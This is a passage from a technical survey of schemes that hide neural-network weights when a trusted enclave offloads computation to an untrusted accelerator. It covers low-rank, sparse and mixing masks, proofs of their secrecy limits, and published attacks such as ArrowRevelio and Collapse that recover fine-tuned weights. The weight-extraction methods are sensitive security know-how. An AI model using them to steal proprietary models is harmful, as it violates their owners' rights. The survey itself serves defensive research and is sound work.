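The sign ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse for matrices that have none. In the example with 42 factors, an attacker who knows 41 masks can calculate all the others, provided that the known masks link every factor to the rest. The attacker can tell which known masks share a factor because their column or row spaces coincide. If a few dozen unchanged matrices provide these links, factor reuse lets the attacker recover all 417 matrices exactly, including the ones that contain the secret.

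Suppose instead that LoRA changed every matrix. After the attacker subtracts the public weights, each layer contains a low-rank residual plus a low-rank mask. When the two have similar strength, the attacker can't tell them apart from a single layer. Two layers that share A make this possible, because their column spaces both contain the mask subspace, while their residuals presumably point in different directions. A layer that shares B reveals the mask's row space in the same way. Once the attacker knows both spaces, only an 8 by 8 block of the residual stays hidden, and the parts outside that block fully determine a residual of rank 8 or so. Factor reuse would therefore remove the protection in the one case that favoured a plain low-rank mask. The derivation assumes that the residuals of different layers have no directions in common, since these would also appear in the intersection of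 the column or row spaces.

Full fine-tuning gives the attacker the least. The residuals then have high rank, so no exact intersection exists, but the attacker can place all layers that share A side by side and use a single SVD to look for common directions. In the example, about 20 matrices share each A, which roughly halves the size of the smallest mask the SVD can detect under the random-matrix rule used earlier. The gain is small because masks large enough to hide the columns' directions are already easy to find in a single layer. Sharing A also doesn't reveal the part of the weights inside the mask subspace, since each layer has different weights there.

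Combining reuse with refreshing would be less secure than either alone. If a refresh only re-pairs stored factors, a matrix may keep its A and receive a new B. The difference between the two exposures then has rank r instead of 2r and reveals the subspace of A exactly. Because other layers use the same A, the attacker also learns their mask subspace, even if the TEE has never refreshed their masks.

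## Privacy guarantees and limits proved for low-rank masks

The attacks on LoRO and ArrowCloak exploited decimal arithmetic, a public base model or repeated exposures of the same weights. Cohen and colleagues studied what a low-rank mask hides from a server that has none of these advantages but has unlimited computing power. They proved guarantees and limits for the protocol in which a user masks both matrices of a product. The strongest guarantees assume that every entry of the secret matrices is uniformly random, which is not true of any trained network.

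### Uniform randomness in a finite field

A finite field contains a finite number of elements, written q. One example is the integers that wrap around at a prime. With the prime 5, they are 0 to 4, and 3 + 4 = 2. The smallest field has q = 2 and contains only 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0.

A fully random mask hides the weights perfectly in such a field. If a mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 4, so is its sum with any secret.

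A random mask cannot completely hide a real number, because no probability distribution treats all real numbers equally. Every mask has a range in which it usually falls. If the mask rarely exceeds 100, an exposed value of 130 suggests that the secret is large. In *Analog Secure Distributed Matrix Multiplication*, Makkonen and Hollanti (2025) therefore only limit the leak in schemes that use real or complex numbers. Their bound on the leaked information is inversely proportional to the variance of the mask, so it never reaches zero.

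### Two ways to draw the mask

Cohen and colleagues analyse two ways of drawing a mask R of rank at most r:

- *Random factors:* the user draws every entry of A and B uniformly and computes R = AB^T.
- *Uniform choice:* the user gives every matrix of rank at most r the same probability. In practice, the user first draws a rank, with the right probability for each, and then multiplies random factors of exactly that rank.

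The two methods differ noticeably for small matrices. Over the two-element field, ten of the sixteen 2 by 2 matrices have rank 0 or 1, so a uniform choice among them gives each a probability of 1/10. Random factors give sixteen equally likely pairs of columns. Seven of these pairs produce the zero matrix, so the mask hides nothing with probability 7/16. The other nine each produce a different matrix of rank 1. For a 4,096-wide matrix and r = 8, both methods almost always produce a mask of rank exactly 8, so the difference is negligible.

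Cohen and colleagues describe what the server learns in terms of rank distance, from the theory of error-correcting codes. The rank distance between two matrices is the rank of their difference. The survey *Rank-Metric Codes and Their Applications* (2022) defines a ball of radius r around a matrix as the set of all matrices at a rank distance of at most r from it. In the first worked example, the mask changed all nine entries of W, but the exposed matrix was at a rank distance of only 1 from W.

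Since the mask has rank at most r, the secret matrix must lie in the ball of radius r around the exposed one. If the user chose the mask uniformly, the server learns nothing else, and the relative probabilities of the candidates inside the ball stay the same. With random factors, the exposure also changes these relative probabilities. In the 2 by 2 example, if all candidates were equally likely before, the exposed matrix becomes seven times as likely to be the secret as any other candidate in the ball.

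The result for uniformly chosen masks holds for any distribution of the secret matrix. If that distribution allows only one matrix in the ball, the server can identify the secret. Two candidates can produce the same exposed matrix only if they are within rank distance 2r of each other (16 for a rank-8 mask).

### Counting the randomness

The factors A and B together contain 2nr field elements, while an n by n weight matrix contains n². Over the two-element field with n = 4,096 and r = 8, the user masks 16.8 million secret bits with at most 65,536 random bits.

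Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message, and a low-rank mask uses a much shorter one. If the weights are uniform, the server learns at least 16,777,216 − 65,536 bits about them from the exposed matrix, which is 99.6% of the total. Only about 2^65,474 of the original 2^16,777,216 candidates differ from the exposed matrix by a possible mask.

A leak of this size need not help the server answer any particular question about the weights. Li and El Gamal (2014), in *Maximal Correlation Secrecy*, illustrate this with a two-bit message (a number from 0 to 3) and a one-bit key. One cipher encrypts the first bit perfectly and sends the second in the clear. Another adds the key to the number, modulo 4. Both ciphers leak exactly one bit of information, but under the second cipher an eavesdropper can guess neither bit of the message correctly more than 75% of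 the time.

### Maximal-correlation secrecy

Li and El Gamal therefore proposed a measure based on what an eavesdropper, here the server, can estimate. This measure, the maximal correlation ρ, is the largest correlation between any numerical property of the secret, such as one entry or the sum of a row, and any quantity the server can compute from what it sees. It is 0 if the exposed matrix is independent of the secret, and 1 if the matrix reveals some property exactly. For any property, seeing the exposed matrix reduces the mean squared error of the server's best estimate by at most a fraction ρ². For a yes-or-no property of a uniform secret, seeing the matrix raises the chance of a correct guess by at most ρ/2.

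Cohen and colleagues prove that for uniform square matrices and either way of drawing the mask,

ρ ≤ q^(−r).

With random factors, ρ is exactly q^(−r). Over the two-element field, a single entry shows where this number comes from. Each entry of the mask is a sum of r products of two random bits. One such product is 1 only a quarter of the time, so at r = 1 the mask leaves an entry unchanged with probability 3/4. A server that simply reads off the exposed entry is then right 75% of the time. Each additional product halves the advantage over a coin toss, so at rank r the server is right with probability

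1/2 + 1/2^(r+1).

At r = 10, this is 50.049%. By the theorem, no other method can do better on this entry, however much computation it uses, and no other yes-or-no property of the matrix gives the server a larger improvement over its best prior guess.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues consider sums of selected mask entries over the two-element field and calculate how much more often each sum is 0 than 1. If the pattern of selected entries has rank k, the difference between the two probabilities is 2^(−rk) for random factors. A single entry is a pattern of rank 1. Two entries in different rows and columns form a pattern of rank 2, so the mask hides their sum much better than it hides either entry alone. Every function of the matrix is a combination of such sums. For a uniform secret, the mask dampens each sum separately, so the rank-1 patterns, which it dampens least, limit the guarantee.

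The bound also applies to everything the server sees in the two-sided protocol, which is both masked matrices and their product. The product gives the server no additional information, because the server computes it from the masked matrices. Since the user draws the two masks independently, properties that involve both secrets are no easier to estimate than properties of one.

Larger fields make the guarantee much stronger. The 8-bit weights and inputs in the discussion of rounding need a field with about 132 million elements. In that field, a rank-1 mask limits ρ to less than 10^(−8), and a rank-8 mask limits it to about 10^(−65). In a small field, the user can raise the rank slowly as matrices grow. With r = 24 over the two-element field, ρ is at most 1/4,096² for a 4,096-wide matrix. If the rank grows with the logarithm of n, as in this example, the user's work grows only as n² log n.

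### No low-rank mask does much better

Cohen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the maximal correlation for every mask of rank at most r drawn independently of the input, whatever the mask's distribution. For r ≤ n − 2, the maximal correlation is at least q^(−r)/2. For a fixed field and r small compared with n, the lower bound approaches q^(−r), so both ways of drawing the mask are close to optimal.

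The lower bound still holds if the user multiplies the masked matrix on both sides by secret invertible matrices, such as the permutations and column scalings that other schemes use. The proof relies on the rank of the secret matrix. Adding a mask of rank r changes that rank by at most r, and multiplying by invertible matrices does not change it, so the rank of the exposed matrix remains correlated with the rank of the secret one.

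Permutations and other invertible transformations can still be useful despite this lower bound. The bound concerns the property that the server can estimate best, and knowing the rank of a weight matrix is of little use to a thief. A secret transformation might hide individual entries much better without hiding the rank any better.

Limiting the mask's rank greatly reduces the secrecy obtained from a given number of random bits. Li and El Gamal show that a cipher without a rank limit can reach a small ρ with a key of about 2 log₂(1/ρ) bits, plus a small term that grows with the logarithm of the message length. By their formula, 65,536 random bits could bring ρ for a 4,096-wide binary matrix down to about 2^(−32,755), whereas a rank-8 mask using the same number of bits reaches only 2^(−8). The advantage of the low rank is that the user can subtract the mask's contribution from the product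 with little computation.

### Rows and columns taken together

A model owner may also want to protect a whole row of weights, or several rows at once. For this, Cohen and colleagues build on *individual security*, which means that an eavesdropper learns nothing about any single message but may learn something about how the messages relate to one another. *Secure Multi-Source Multicast* (Cohen and Cohen, 2017) studied this property for messages sent through a network.

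For low-rank masks, each row of the secret matrix counts as a message. Pick k rows, with k no larger than r, before looking at the exposed matrix. If the secret matrix is uniform, these rows are nearly independent of the entire exposed matrix. The remaining dependence, measured as the largest possible change in the probability of any event, is at most

q^(k−r) / (q − 1)

for random factors. A uniformly chosen mask adds the probability that its rank is below r, which is negligible for a 4,096-wide matrix at r = 8. The same bounds hold for columns.

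Over the two-element field with r = 8, the error is at most 1/128 for one row and 1/16 for four rows. For eight rows the bound is 1, which gives no guarantee because a probability cannot change by more than 1. Over the field with 132 million elements, the error for eight rows is below 10^(−8).

The chosen k rows of the mask are the corresponding k rows of A multiplied by B^T. If those rows of A are linearly independent, the product is uniformly random and perfectly masks the k secret rows. Linear independence requires k ≤ r, because each row of A has only r entries.

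Outside knowledge about some rows can expose the others. Cohen and Cohen warn that an eavesdropper who obtains one message by another route may learn something about the rest. Suppose fine-tuning left eight rows of a public weight matrix unchanged, and the server knows which ones. Subtracting these rows from their masked versions reveals eight rows of the rank-8 mask. If those mask rows are linearly independent, they span its row space, and each remaining secret row has only q^8 candidates over a field of q elements, or 256 when q = 2. If the server also knows eight columns of the weight matrix, it can compute the whole mask, provided that the 8 by 8 block of the mask where the known rows and columns cross is invertible.

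### Why differential privacy fails

Differential privacy is a stricter standard, which requires the distribution of the exposed matrix to be almost the same whichever value any single entry of the secret matrix has. For any two secret matrices that differ in one entry, and any set of possible exposed matrices, the probability that the exposed matrix falls in that set under one secret must be at most e^ε times the probability under the other, plus δ. Small values of ε and δ mean strong privacy. At δ = 1 the condition always holds, so it gives no protection.

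Low-rank masks fail this test. The server can distinguish the zero matrix from a matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 1 by computing the rank after masking. The masked zero matrix has rank at most r, while the other masked matrix almost always has rank r + 1 when the user draws the mask in either of the two ways above and r is much smaller than n.

A cleverer distribution of masks would not solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues prove that for every low-rank mask drawn independently of the input,

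δ ≥ 1 − ((e^ε + q − 1) log₂ q / (q − 1)) × (r/n).

For q = 2, ε = 1, n = 4,096 and r = 8, the factor in front of r/n is e + 1 ≈ 3.718 and r/n is 1/512, so the bound gives δ ≥ 1 − 0.0073 ≈ 0.993. In the field with 132 million elements, δ must still be at least about 0.947.

The proof compares the randomness that differential privacy needs with the randomness that the mask contains. If the server could predict an entry of the mask from the others, it could check whether the exposed matrix fits the prediction and so detect a change in the secret entry. Differential privacy with a small δ therefore requires every one of the n² mask entries to be hard to predict from the rest. This takes at least

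2n²(q − 1)(1 − δ) / (e^ε + q − 1)

bits of randomness in total. The mask contains at most 2nr log₂ q bits, and comparing the two amounts gives the bound.

Reaching δ = 0.01 in the binary example would require a rank of at least 1,091. At that rank, recovering the result in the two-sided protocol would take slightly more multiplications than computing the product without the server.

The result is consistent with the bound on maximal correlation. Differential privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbouring matrices, including pairs that contain the zero matrix, which almost never occurs when secrets are uniformly random. Maximal-correlation secrecy averages over those random secrets, so a few matrices that the mask hides poorly hardly affect it.

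### What happens when the weights are not uniform

Real weights are closer to the zero-matrix case, because the server knows a great deal about them in advance. Cohen and colleagues extend their guessing bound to such inputs with a correction from Li and El Gamal. Let p(m) be the probability that the server assigns to each possible pair m of secret matrices before seeing anything. The distance from uniformity, in bits, is

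Δ = log₂(q^(2n²) Σ p(m)²),

where the sum runs over all possible pairs. Uniform inputs have Δ = 0. If the server can rule out half of all pairs and considers the rest equally likely, Δ = 1, and each further halving adds one bit. For any property, the server's chance of guessing correctly then improves by at most

2^(Δ/2) q^(−r),

or half as much for a yes-or-no property.

The general bound gives no guarantee once it reaches 1, which happens at Δ = 2r log₂ q. For a rank-8 mask over the two-element field, that is 16 bits, so knowing 16 entries of a 4,096-wide matrix in advance removes the guarantee for all the others. In the field with 132 million elements, where each entry takes about 27 bits, the limit for a rank-8 mask is about 432 bits.

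An ordinary neural network exceeds this limit once its owner converts the weights to integers. An 8-bit weight can take 255 values, while the field has 132 million elements. Even if all 255 values were equally likely, each weight would add about 19 bits to Δ, so 23 weights would exceed the 432-bit limit. A 4,096-wide matrix has 16.8 million weights and adds about 319 million bits. Increasing the mask's rank would not raise the limit enough, since even a rank of 4,095 would allow only about 221,000 bits.

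Trained weights are also unevenly distributed among the values they can take. In *NeuralZip*, Bravo, Horváth and colleagues (2026) found that the eight exponent bits of weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, carry only 2.7 to 3.3 bits of information. These bits set a number's order of magnitude. In *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate that four to five of the 16 bits are redundant. They also found 4-bit weights that take up six to ten times as much space as their information content requires, so conversion to integers does not remove the unevenness. Both measurements ignore any dependence between weights, which would make the weights more predictable still.

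The server can learn much more from a public base model. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, compared fine-tuned models with their bases. The differences were small and centred on zero, and the sign of a weight almost never changed. Storing only the bits that differ reduced the size of many models by more than half. A server with the right base model can therefore guess nearly every sign before it receives any masked weights. The theorem limits only the improvement over such prior guesses, so it would not prevent them even if the bound were not vacuous.

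An empty bound does not prove that the mask leaks. For example, sixteen known bits remove the guarantee for a rank-8 binary mask, but they probably do not help the server much in practice. A rough count of the mask's randomness better indicates when the secret is at risk. If the server's prior knowledge exceeds that randomness, the ball around the exposed matrix will usually contain only one plausible candidate. The threshold is about 65,500 bits for a binary rank-8 mask and about 1.8 million bits with 27-bit field elements, while knowing only that the weights are 8-bit provides 319 million. In principle, then, one exposed matrix is enough to determine the weights, even without a public model, but the count does not show how long finding them would take.

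The strong guarantee assumes uniformly random weights, so it does not cover the successful attacks, which targeted weights that were not uniform. Liu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues also worked with decimal numbers, where a large mask stands out against the weights. A finite field has no comparable notion of size. Adding an independent mask to a uniformly random matrix over the field gives another uniformly random matrix, so no direction in the result stands out.

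ArrowCloak also differs in forming its mask direction from the weight columns. The theorems by Cohen and colleagues require the mask to be independent of the input, so neither their guarantees nor their lower bounds apply directly to ArrowCloak.

### Fresh masks and fixed weights

The protocol also requires a fresh mask for each multiplication. This is safe if the user multiplies new, independent matrices every time, but a neural network reuses its weights for every input. As with any refreshed low-rank mask, three exposures of those weights are generally enough to recover them, even over a finite field.

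The owner could instead expose the masked weights once and draw new masks only for the inputs. If the weights and all the inputs were uniform and independent, the bound of q^(−r) would still hold, because each secret matrix would appear under only one mask. But in a network, the input to each layer after the first depends on the weights of the layers before it, so the secrets are not independent and the correction for non-uniform inputs applies again.

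## Raising the rank and adding further transformations

An attacker with a single exposure cannot determine the r numbers per column that lie inside the mask subspace, so the simplest fix is to raise r. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT-Base, fine-tuned for the sentiment task SST-2. They gave ArrowCloak r shared mask vectors instead of one, each a secret combination of the weight columns, kept the scaling and permutation, and ran ArrowRevelio against the result.

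### Higher ranks

The attacker must now also work out the rank. Liu and colleagues sort the singular values of the exposed matrix from largest to smallest, divide each by the next, and take the position of the largest ratio as the rank. In the earlier worked example, the ratios are about 12 and 1.2, so the rank is one. To avoid false alarms, the attacker accepts the result only if the largest ratio is at least 10 and at least 1.5 times the second largest.

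This estimate was correct for all 72 matrices at each of the nine ranks they tried, from 2 to 512. Even at rank 512, the last singular value that belonged to the mask was at least 95 times the next one. The rest of the attack produced these results:

| Mask rank | TEE's arithmetic, compared with running the layers itself | Column positions recovered | Agreement with the secret model |
|---|---|---|---|
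| 1 | 0.2% | 100% | 99.54% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 100% | 95.53% |
| 128 | 25% | 100% | 90.02% |
| 256 | 50% | 100% | 74.43% |
| 512 | 100% | 99.98% | 48.05% |

SST-2 has two classes, so random guessing would agree with the secret model about half the time. At rank 512 the copy is useless, but by then offloading no longer saves the TEE any arithmetic. At rank 64 the copy still classifies 90.4% of the sentences correctly, against 91.6% for the secret model, even though the TEE does 64 times as much correction work as under the original scheme.

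The attacker can still find the column positions because matching only requires telling the columns apart. Projecting away a rank-512 mask leaves 256 of 768 dimensions. In 256 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two unrelated directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.06, while the similarity between a fine-tuned column and its public counterpart stays close to 1.

A working copy also needs the values in the other 512 dimensions, where the weights and the mask are mixed together. The attack uses the public model's values there, so the copy is fine-tuned in only 256 dimensions. If fine-tuning changed all directions equally, the copy would be missing two-thirds of the change.

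The attack that produced the 48% used no task data. The copy already contains part of the fine-tuning, and an attacker with a few labelled examples could train it further. Liu and colleagues did not test this, so their experiment does not show that the exposed weights are useless to an attacker at rank 512.

Refreshing the mask would also undo much of the gain. Each exposure at rank 512 leaves a different 256 dimensions unmasked, and the attacker can still match the columns across exposures. Three exposures could therefore reveal all 768 dimensions. This attack is derived rather than tested, and its reconstruction might be imprecise. ArrowCloak builds its mask vectors from the weight columns, so the strongest directions in the weights would be hidden most often.

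A rank-r mask hides r of a column's n dimensions. The break-even rank for a square matrix is n/2, so however wide the model is, hiding half of each column takes as much computation as running the layer. Raising the rank also reduces precision. If each of the 512 components were as strong as the original rank-one mask, the whole mask would be roughly √512, or 23, times as long, and the weights would lose another four to five bits.

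Liu and colleagues note that the attack could also fail if the attacker misjudges the rank or if the weakest mask direction is too faint to detect. An owner could try to cause both failures by making the components gradually weaker, so that the singular values show no sharp drop. But the attacker could still remove the strong components, and a few faint ones barely change the columns' directions. Hiding much with faint components alone would take many of them, which brings back the overhead of a high rank.

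### Stacking cheap disguises

If a high rank takes too much computation, an owner might combine a low-rank mask with other disguises that take little. Six of the seven schemes classified by Zhou and colleagues use only one type of disguise. NNSplitter and Magnitude add sparse masks, LoRO adds a low-rank mask, TransLinkGuard permutes columns, and SOTER and TSQP scale columns. The seventh, ArrowCloak, combines several types.

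Zhou and colleagues proved that every affordable combination of these four disguises, in any order and with repetitions, reduces to the form that Collapse attacks,

(W + S + L)DΠ,

where S is a sparse mask, L a low-rank mask, D a column scaling and Π a permutation. The proof rearranges the operations. Suppose an owner scales the columns, adds a low-rank mask, shuffles, adds a sparse mask and scales again:

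((WD₁ + L₁)Π + S₁)D₂ = WD₁ΠD₂ + L₁ΠD₂ + S₁D₂.

1. Shuffling and scaling the columns of a mask changes neither its rank nor its number of non-zero entries. L₁ΠD₂ is therefore still a low-rank mask, and S₁D₂ is still a sparse one.
2. Scaling after a shuffle is the same as scaling before it with the factors rearranged. Swapping two columns and then multiplying them by 2 and 3 gives the same matrix as multiplying them by 3 and 2 and then swapping. D₁ΠD₂ therefore reduces to a single scaling followed by a single shuffle, DΠ.
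3. Applying the inverse of DΠ to both masks moves them inside the bracket, again without changing the rank or the number of non-zero entries.

Additional low-rank masks combine into one whose rank is at most the sum of their ranks, and sparse masks combine in the same way. A single well-chosen set of S, L, D and Π can therefore give the owner everything that a long series of disguises could. Adding enough low-rank masks raises the rank, but with the drawback already described.

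Zhou and colleagues call the combined form the "security boundary" of the four disguises because no combination that is practical to compute can be stronger. An attack that works against it therefore also works against the whole family. The Collapse attack was nearly as accurate against all four disguises together as against a low-rank mask alone.

The number of possible keys does not reliably indicate how strong such a stack is. KV-Cloak protects a language model's cache, the intermediate results it stores about earlier words, with secret row and column transformations, a permutation and a rank-one mask. Its designers cited the number of possible permutations, b! for b shuffled items, as a barrier to brute force. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes an attack that recovers the user's words anyway. KV-Cloak draws a new permutation for each block of text but reuses the other secrets.

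### Mixing columns and rows

Both ArrowRevelio and Collapse depend on the fact that scaling and permutation never combine columns. Once the additive masks are removed, each exposed column is one original column, possibly scaled or moved. Zhou and colleagues therefore propose a disguise that mixes columns in pairs.

Take the first two columns of the earlier example matrix, (3, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 4). The TEE releases their sum, (4, 3, 4), and twice the first plus three times the second, (9, 6, 12). For the input (1, 0, 2), the accelerator returns 12 and 33. The TEE recovers the correct answers as 3 × 12 − 33 = 3 and 33 − 2 × 12 = 9. In general, the mixing matrix consists of 2 by 2 blocks of the form

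```
  1      α
  β   1 + αβ
```

with secret permutations before and after. The determinant of each block is 1, so its inverse always exists, and the inverse of the whole matrix is just as sparse. The TEE needs only a few operations per entry to undo the mixing.

The full extension mixes rows as well. The TEE multiplies the input by a sparse mixing matrix M_X and releases the weights as

M_X⁻¹(W + S + L)M_W,

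where M_W is a second mixing matrix. When the accelerator multiplies the two, M_X cancels. The TEE then undoes M_W and subtracts the corrections for S and L.

Against this scheme, Collapse produced surrogates with an average accuracy of 62.23% over nine model-task pairs, compared with 62.40% for the black-box baseline. Individual results ranged from 15 percentage points below the baseline for ViT-Base to 16 points above it for the smaller Qwen model on SST-2. The shortfalls offer no extra protection, because an attacker can always ignore the exposed weights and use the black-box baseline. Keeping the better of the two models for each pair would give an average of 65.6%, about three points above the baseline. Half of that gain comes from the Qwen result on SST-2, where the baseline is near chance.

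The extension appears to add little computation time. A BERT-Base block took 903 ms with the extension and 923 ms with ArrowCloak, but once again the total was lower only because the transfers happened to be faster. Without transfers, the extension took 591 ms, 11% more than ArrowCloak's 533 ms. The increase comes from the phase in which the TEE disguises the data, which took 139 ms instead of 67 ms. Zhou and colleagues attribute the extra time to mixing the input.

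The security result is much weaker evidence than the timings. Zhou and colleagues ran Collapse with the same settings as before, without adapting it to the mixing. They acknowledge this, claim no general security, and leave adapted attacks to future work. LoRO and ArrowCloak also looked secure when their designers tested them only against attacks built for other disguises.

Mixing doesn't raise the rank of L, so a strong low-rank mask still stands out in the singular values, and an attacker who adapts to the mixing can still project the mask away. The protection then comes almost entirely from M_X and M_W. If the owner mixed only the columns, each exposed column would lie close to the plane spanned by two public columns. With 768 columns there are 294,528 such planes, few enough for the attacker to test them all.

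Mixing the rows blocks this direct search, but the accelerator also receives the mixed input XM_X. The attacker can run the public model on the same text to estimate X, at least in the early layers, and look for the pairs of columns that M_X combined. This might reveal M_X and reduce the problem to column mixing, unless the TEE also adds noise to the input. Nobody appears to have tested either attack.

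Pairing weight vectors at random avoids a weakness of GroupCover, a 2024 scheme that also mixes weight vectors but groups them by their distance from one another. Zhou and colleagues point out that the vectors of the public model lie at similar distances, which may help an attacker guess the groups.

### Amulet and SLIM

Two recent designs rely on mixing instead of a low-rank mask and keep the data mixed from one layer to the next. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, use dense mixing matrices, in which every exposed entry combines all the original ones. For layer i, the TEE releases

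Q⁻¹WQ′,

where Q and Q′ are random matrices. The input arrives as PXQ, so the accelerator computes P(XW)Q′, and the next layer's exposed weights begin with the inverse of Q′. The TEE has to step in only twice, to disguise the input and to restore the final output. It can therefore use dense matrices that would be far too expensive to undo after every layer.

Activation functions are the difficult part because they work on individual numbers and give wrong results on mixed ones. Before each activation function, Amulet replaces the dense mixing with a secret shuffle and hides the values among many extra ones. The accelerator applies the function and then restores the dense mixing.

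Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model on the same GPU and was 8 to 9 times as fast as running everything in the TEE. The exposed model takes up 32% more space for the image classifier ResNet-18 and three times as much space for the larger ResNet-152. The TEE took 4.5 seconds to prepare GPT-2 small and another 0.7 seconds of preparation for each later run, which it can do while the device is idle.

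Mao and colleagues claim that the exposed data contain zero information about the weights. Taken literally, this cannot be true for real-valued matrices. Multiplying by invertible matrices preserves the rank of W, and doubling every weight doubles every exposed entry. These leaks may be harmless, but the attention layers reveal more. In each attention head, the matrices W_v and W_o are exposed as

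N⁻¹W_vS and S⁻¹W_oN,

with the same N and S in both. An attacker who multiplies the two gets N⁻¹(W_vW_o)N, in which S has cancelled. This product has the same eigenvalues as the secret W_vW_o. The proof treats each layer separately and so does not account for secrets that several matrices share.

A public base model could make this leak serious. If E is the exposed product and A is the public version of W_vW_o, then NE ≈ AN, because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. These equations are linear in the unknown entries of N, and each of BERT-Base's twelve heads supplies another set for the same N. An attacker who solved them would not need S, because the head's output depends only on the product W_vW_o. Whether the small differences between the public and secret weights would spoil the solution is untested. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) studies a related design with mixing on both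 sides and describes the same general approach, in which an attacker aligns the exposed weights with the public ones to estimate the secret transformation.

An attacker might also exploit the shuffled activations. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) presents an attack on systems that reveal intermediate values in shuffled order. The attacker aligns the values from many queries and solves for the weights between consecutive layers. The recovered weights are shuffled, but a model using them works as well as the original. Amulet's additional values and fresh secrets for each run would make the alignment harder. No attack on Amulet seems to have been published.

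*SLIM*, presented at ICML in 2026, also lets mixed data pass through consecutive layers. Wang, Guan and colleagues mix groups of weight vectors with Householder matrices and shuffle them between rounds. They report speeds up to 13.8 times those of earlier obfuscation schemes and claim robust security.

A Householder matrix is a reflection, I − 2uu^T, where I is the identity matrix and u a vector of length one. Applied to the columns of W, it gives

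W − 2(Wu)u^T,

which is W plus a rank-one mask. As in ArrowCloak, the mask direction Wu is a combination of the weight columns, and the TEE can undo the reflection cheaply because the added term has rank one. SLIM applies many such reflections to different groups, so the total change need not have a low rank.

Reflections and permutations are orthogonal, so they preserve lengths and angles, which limits what they can hide. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) shows that when a model's intermediate data is mixed with an orthogonal matrix, an attacker can cancel the matrix by multiplying the mixed data by their own transpose. For weights, mixing the columns with an orthogonal matrix leaves WW^T unchanged, so the attacker learns the length of every row and the angles between rows. Mixing the rows too would hide those angles but still expose the singular values of W, which an attacker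 could compare with the public model's. A general invertible matrix avoids this leak, but the TEE then has to compute its inverse, which takes on the order of n³ operations for n mixed vectors. Undoing the mixing can also magnify the accelerator's rounding errors.

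## Masks whose secrecy rests on a hardness assumption

LoRO and ArrowCloak looked secure because the attacks their designers tried had failed. Cryptographers usually want stronger evidence, in the form of a reduction. This is a proof that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that many people have failed to solve quickly. The scheme can still fail if somebody finds a fast solution to that problem, but an attacker cannot break it merely by noticing a pattern the designer overlooked.

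ArrowCloak's argument that its mask is secret under a hardness assumption turned out to be wrong. A similar argument works for a different mask, the sum of a low-rank product and sparse random errors.

### What a reduction must show

To prove that recovering the weights is hard, the designer converts an arbitrary instance of the hard problem into a masked model and shows that recovering this model's weights would also reveal the solution to that instance. If the problem is hard, no program can recover the weights quickly.

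A reduction in the opposite direction is no evidence of security. For example, an ordinary system of linear equations is a system with errors in which every error is zero, so a program that solves systems with errors would also solve ordinary ones. Ordinary systems are still easy to solve with school algebra.

### Linear equations with errors

In *learning with errors* (LWE), the attacker sees a random matrix A and the vector As + e modulo a fixed number, and has to find the secret vector s. The entries of e are small random errors.

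Modulo 17, solving the exact equations 2x + y = 11 and x + 4y = 6 gives the secret (3, 5). If errors of +1 and −1 change the right-hand sides to 12 and 5, the same method gives (11, 7), because it involves division modulo 17, which spreads small errors over the whole range.

The wraparound is essential to the problem's hardness. Liu and colleagues cite a result by Bootle and others that, under mild conditions, the secret in the same problem over ordinary integers is easy to find with least-squares regression, the standard way to fit a line through noisy data.

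*Learning parity with noise* (LPN) uses sparse errors instead of small ones. *Practical Secure Delegated Linear Algebra with Trapdoored Matrices* (Braverman and Newman, 2025) defines each error as zero with probability 1 − μ and a uniformly random number otherwise. Most equations are then correct, but the attacker does not know which. "Parity" comes from the original version of the problem, in which all numbers are 0 or 1.

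Masks need a stronger form of these assumptions, in which no fast program can distinguish As + e from a uniformly random vector. If a mask can't be distinguished from a uniformly random one, neither can its sum with any weights, no matter how much the attacker already knows about those weights. Predictable weights weaken the guarantees that Cohen and colleagues proved for plain low-rank masks, but not this one. However, this guarantee holds only against attackers with limited computing power, and only if the assumption is true.

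### ArrowCloak's hardness argument

Wang, Dong and colleagues write that ArrowCloak "can be reduced to the LWE problem". Its scaling, masking and shuffling amount to multiplying W by a single secret matrix, T = (D + kq^T)Π, so the exposed weights are W′ = WT. With W_pub for the public weights and F for the fine-tuning residual, this gives

W_pub = W′T⁻¹ − F.

The equation resembles LWE. W′ corresponds to the random matrix A, T⁻¹ to the secret, −F to the errors, and W_pub to the published result. Wang, Dong and colleagues converted the matrices to integers and used histograms and statistical tests to argue that the residual looks like an LWE error.

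Liu and colleagues found that the argument fails at several points, the first being that its reduction runs in the wrong direction. Rewriting ArrowCloak as an LWE problem shows at most that anyone who can solve LWE can break ArrowCloak. The owner needs a proof that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can solve LWE, and the ArrowCloak paper doesn't contain one.

The conversion to integers also breaks the equation. Wang, Dong and colleagues multiply every matrix by the same large factor before rounding. This scales W_pub and F by the factor, but the product W′T⁻¹ by the factor squared. With a factor of 10, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 becomes 5 × 6 = 3, which is false even modulo 17, because 30 leaves a remainder of 13. A correct conversion would have to rescale the product and account for the rounding errors.

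Finally, the matrices do not have the distributions that LWE requires. The random matrix A should be uniform and independent of the errors, but W′ and F both depend on the secret weights. T⁻¹ is also highly structured. The inverse of a diagonal matrix plus a rank-one matrix has the same form, so a permutation and about 12,000 numbers determine all 16.8 million entries of T⁻¹ in a 4,096-wide layer. Wang, Dong and colleagues ran their statistical tests only on the residual, so they could not have detected these dependences.

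Chiang, Zingg, Kostiainen and Capkun had also criticised the LWE argument in July 2026, in an appendix to their paper on MOSAIC, their own masking system. According to Liu and colleagues, the appendix identifies a flaw in the argument but does not examine whether an attacker could recover the weights in practice.

A scheme can be secure even if its proof is wrong, and Liu and colleagues do not treat these gaps as a break. Their attack, ArrowRevelio, breaks the scheme without solving any LWE problem, by finding the shared mask direction directly from the exposed weights.

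### Adding sparse errors to a low-rank mask

LPN leads to a mask with a valid reduction. Over a finite field, the TEE draws

R = AB^T + S,

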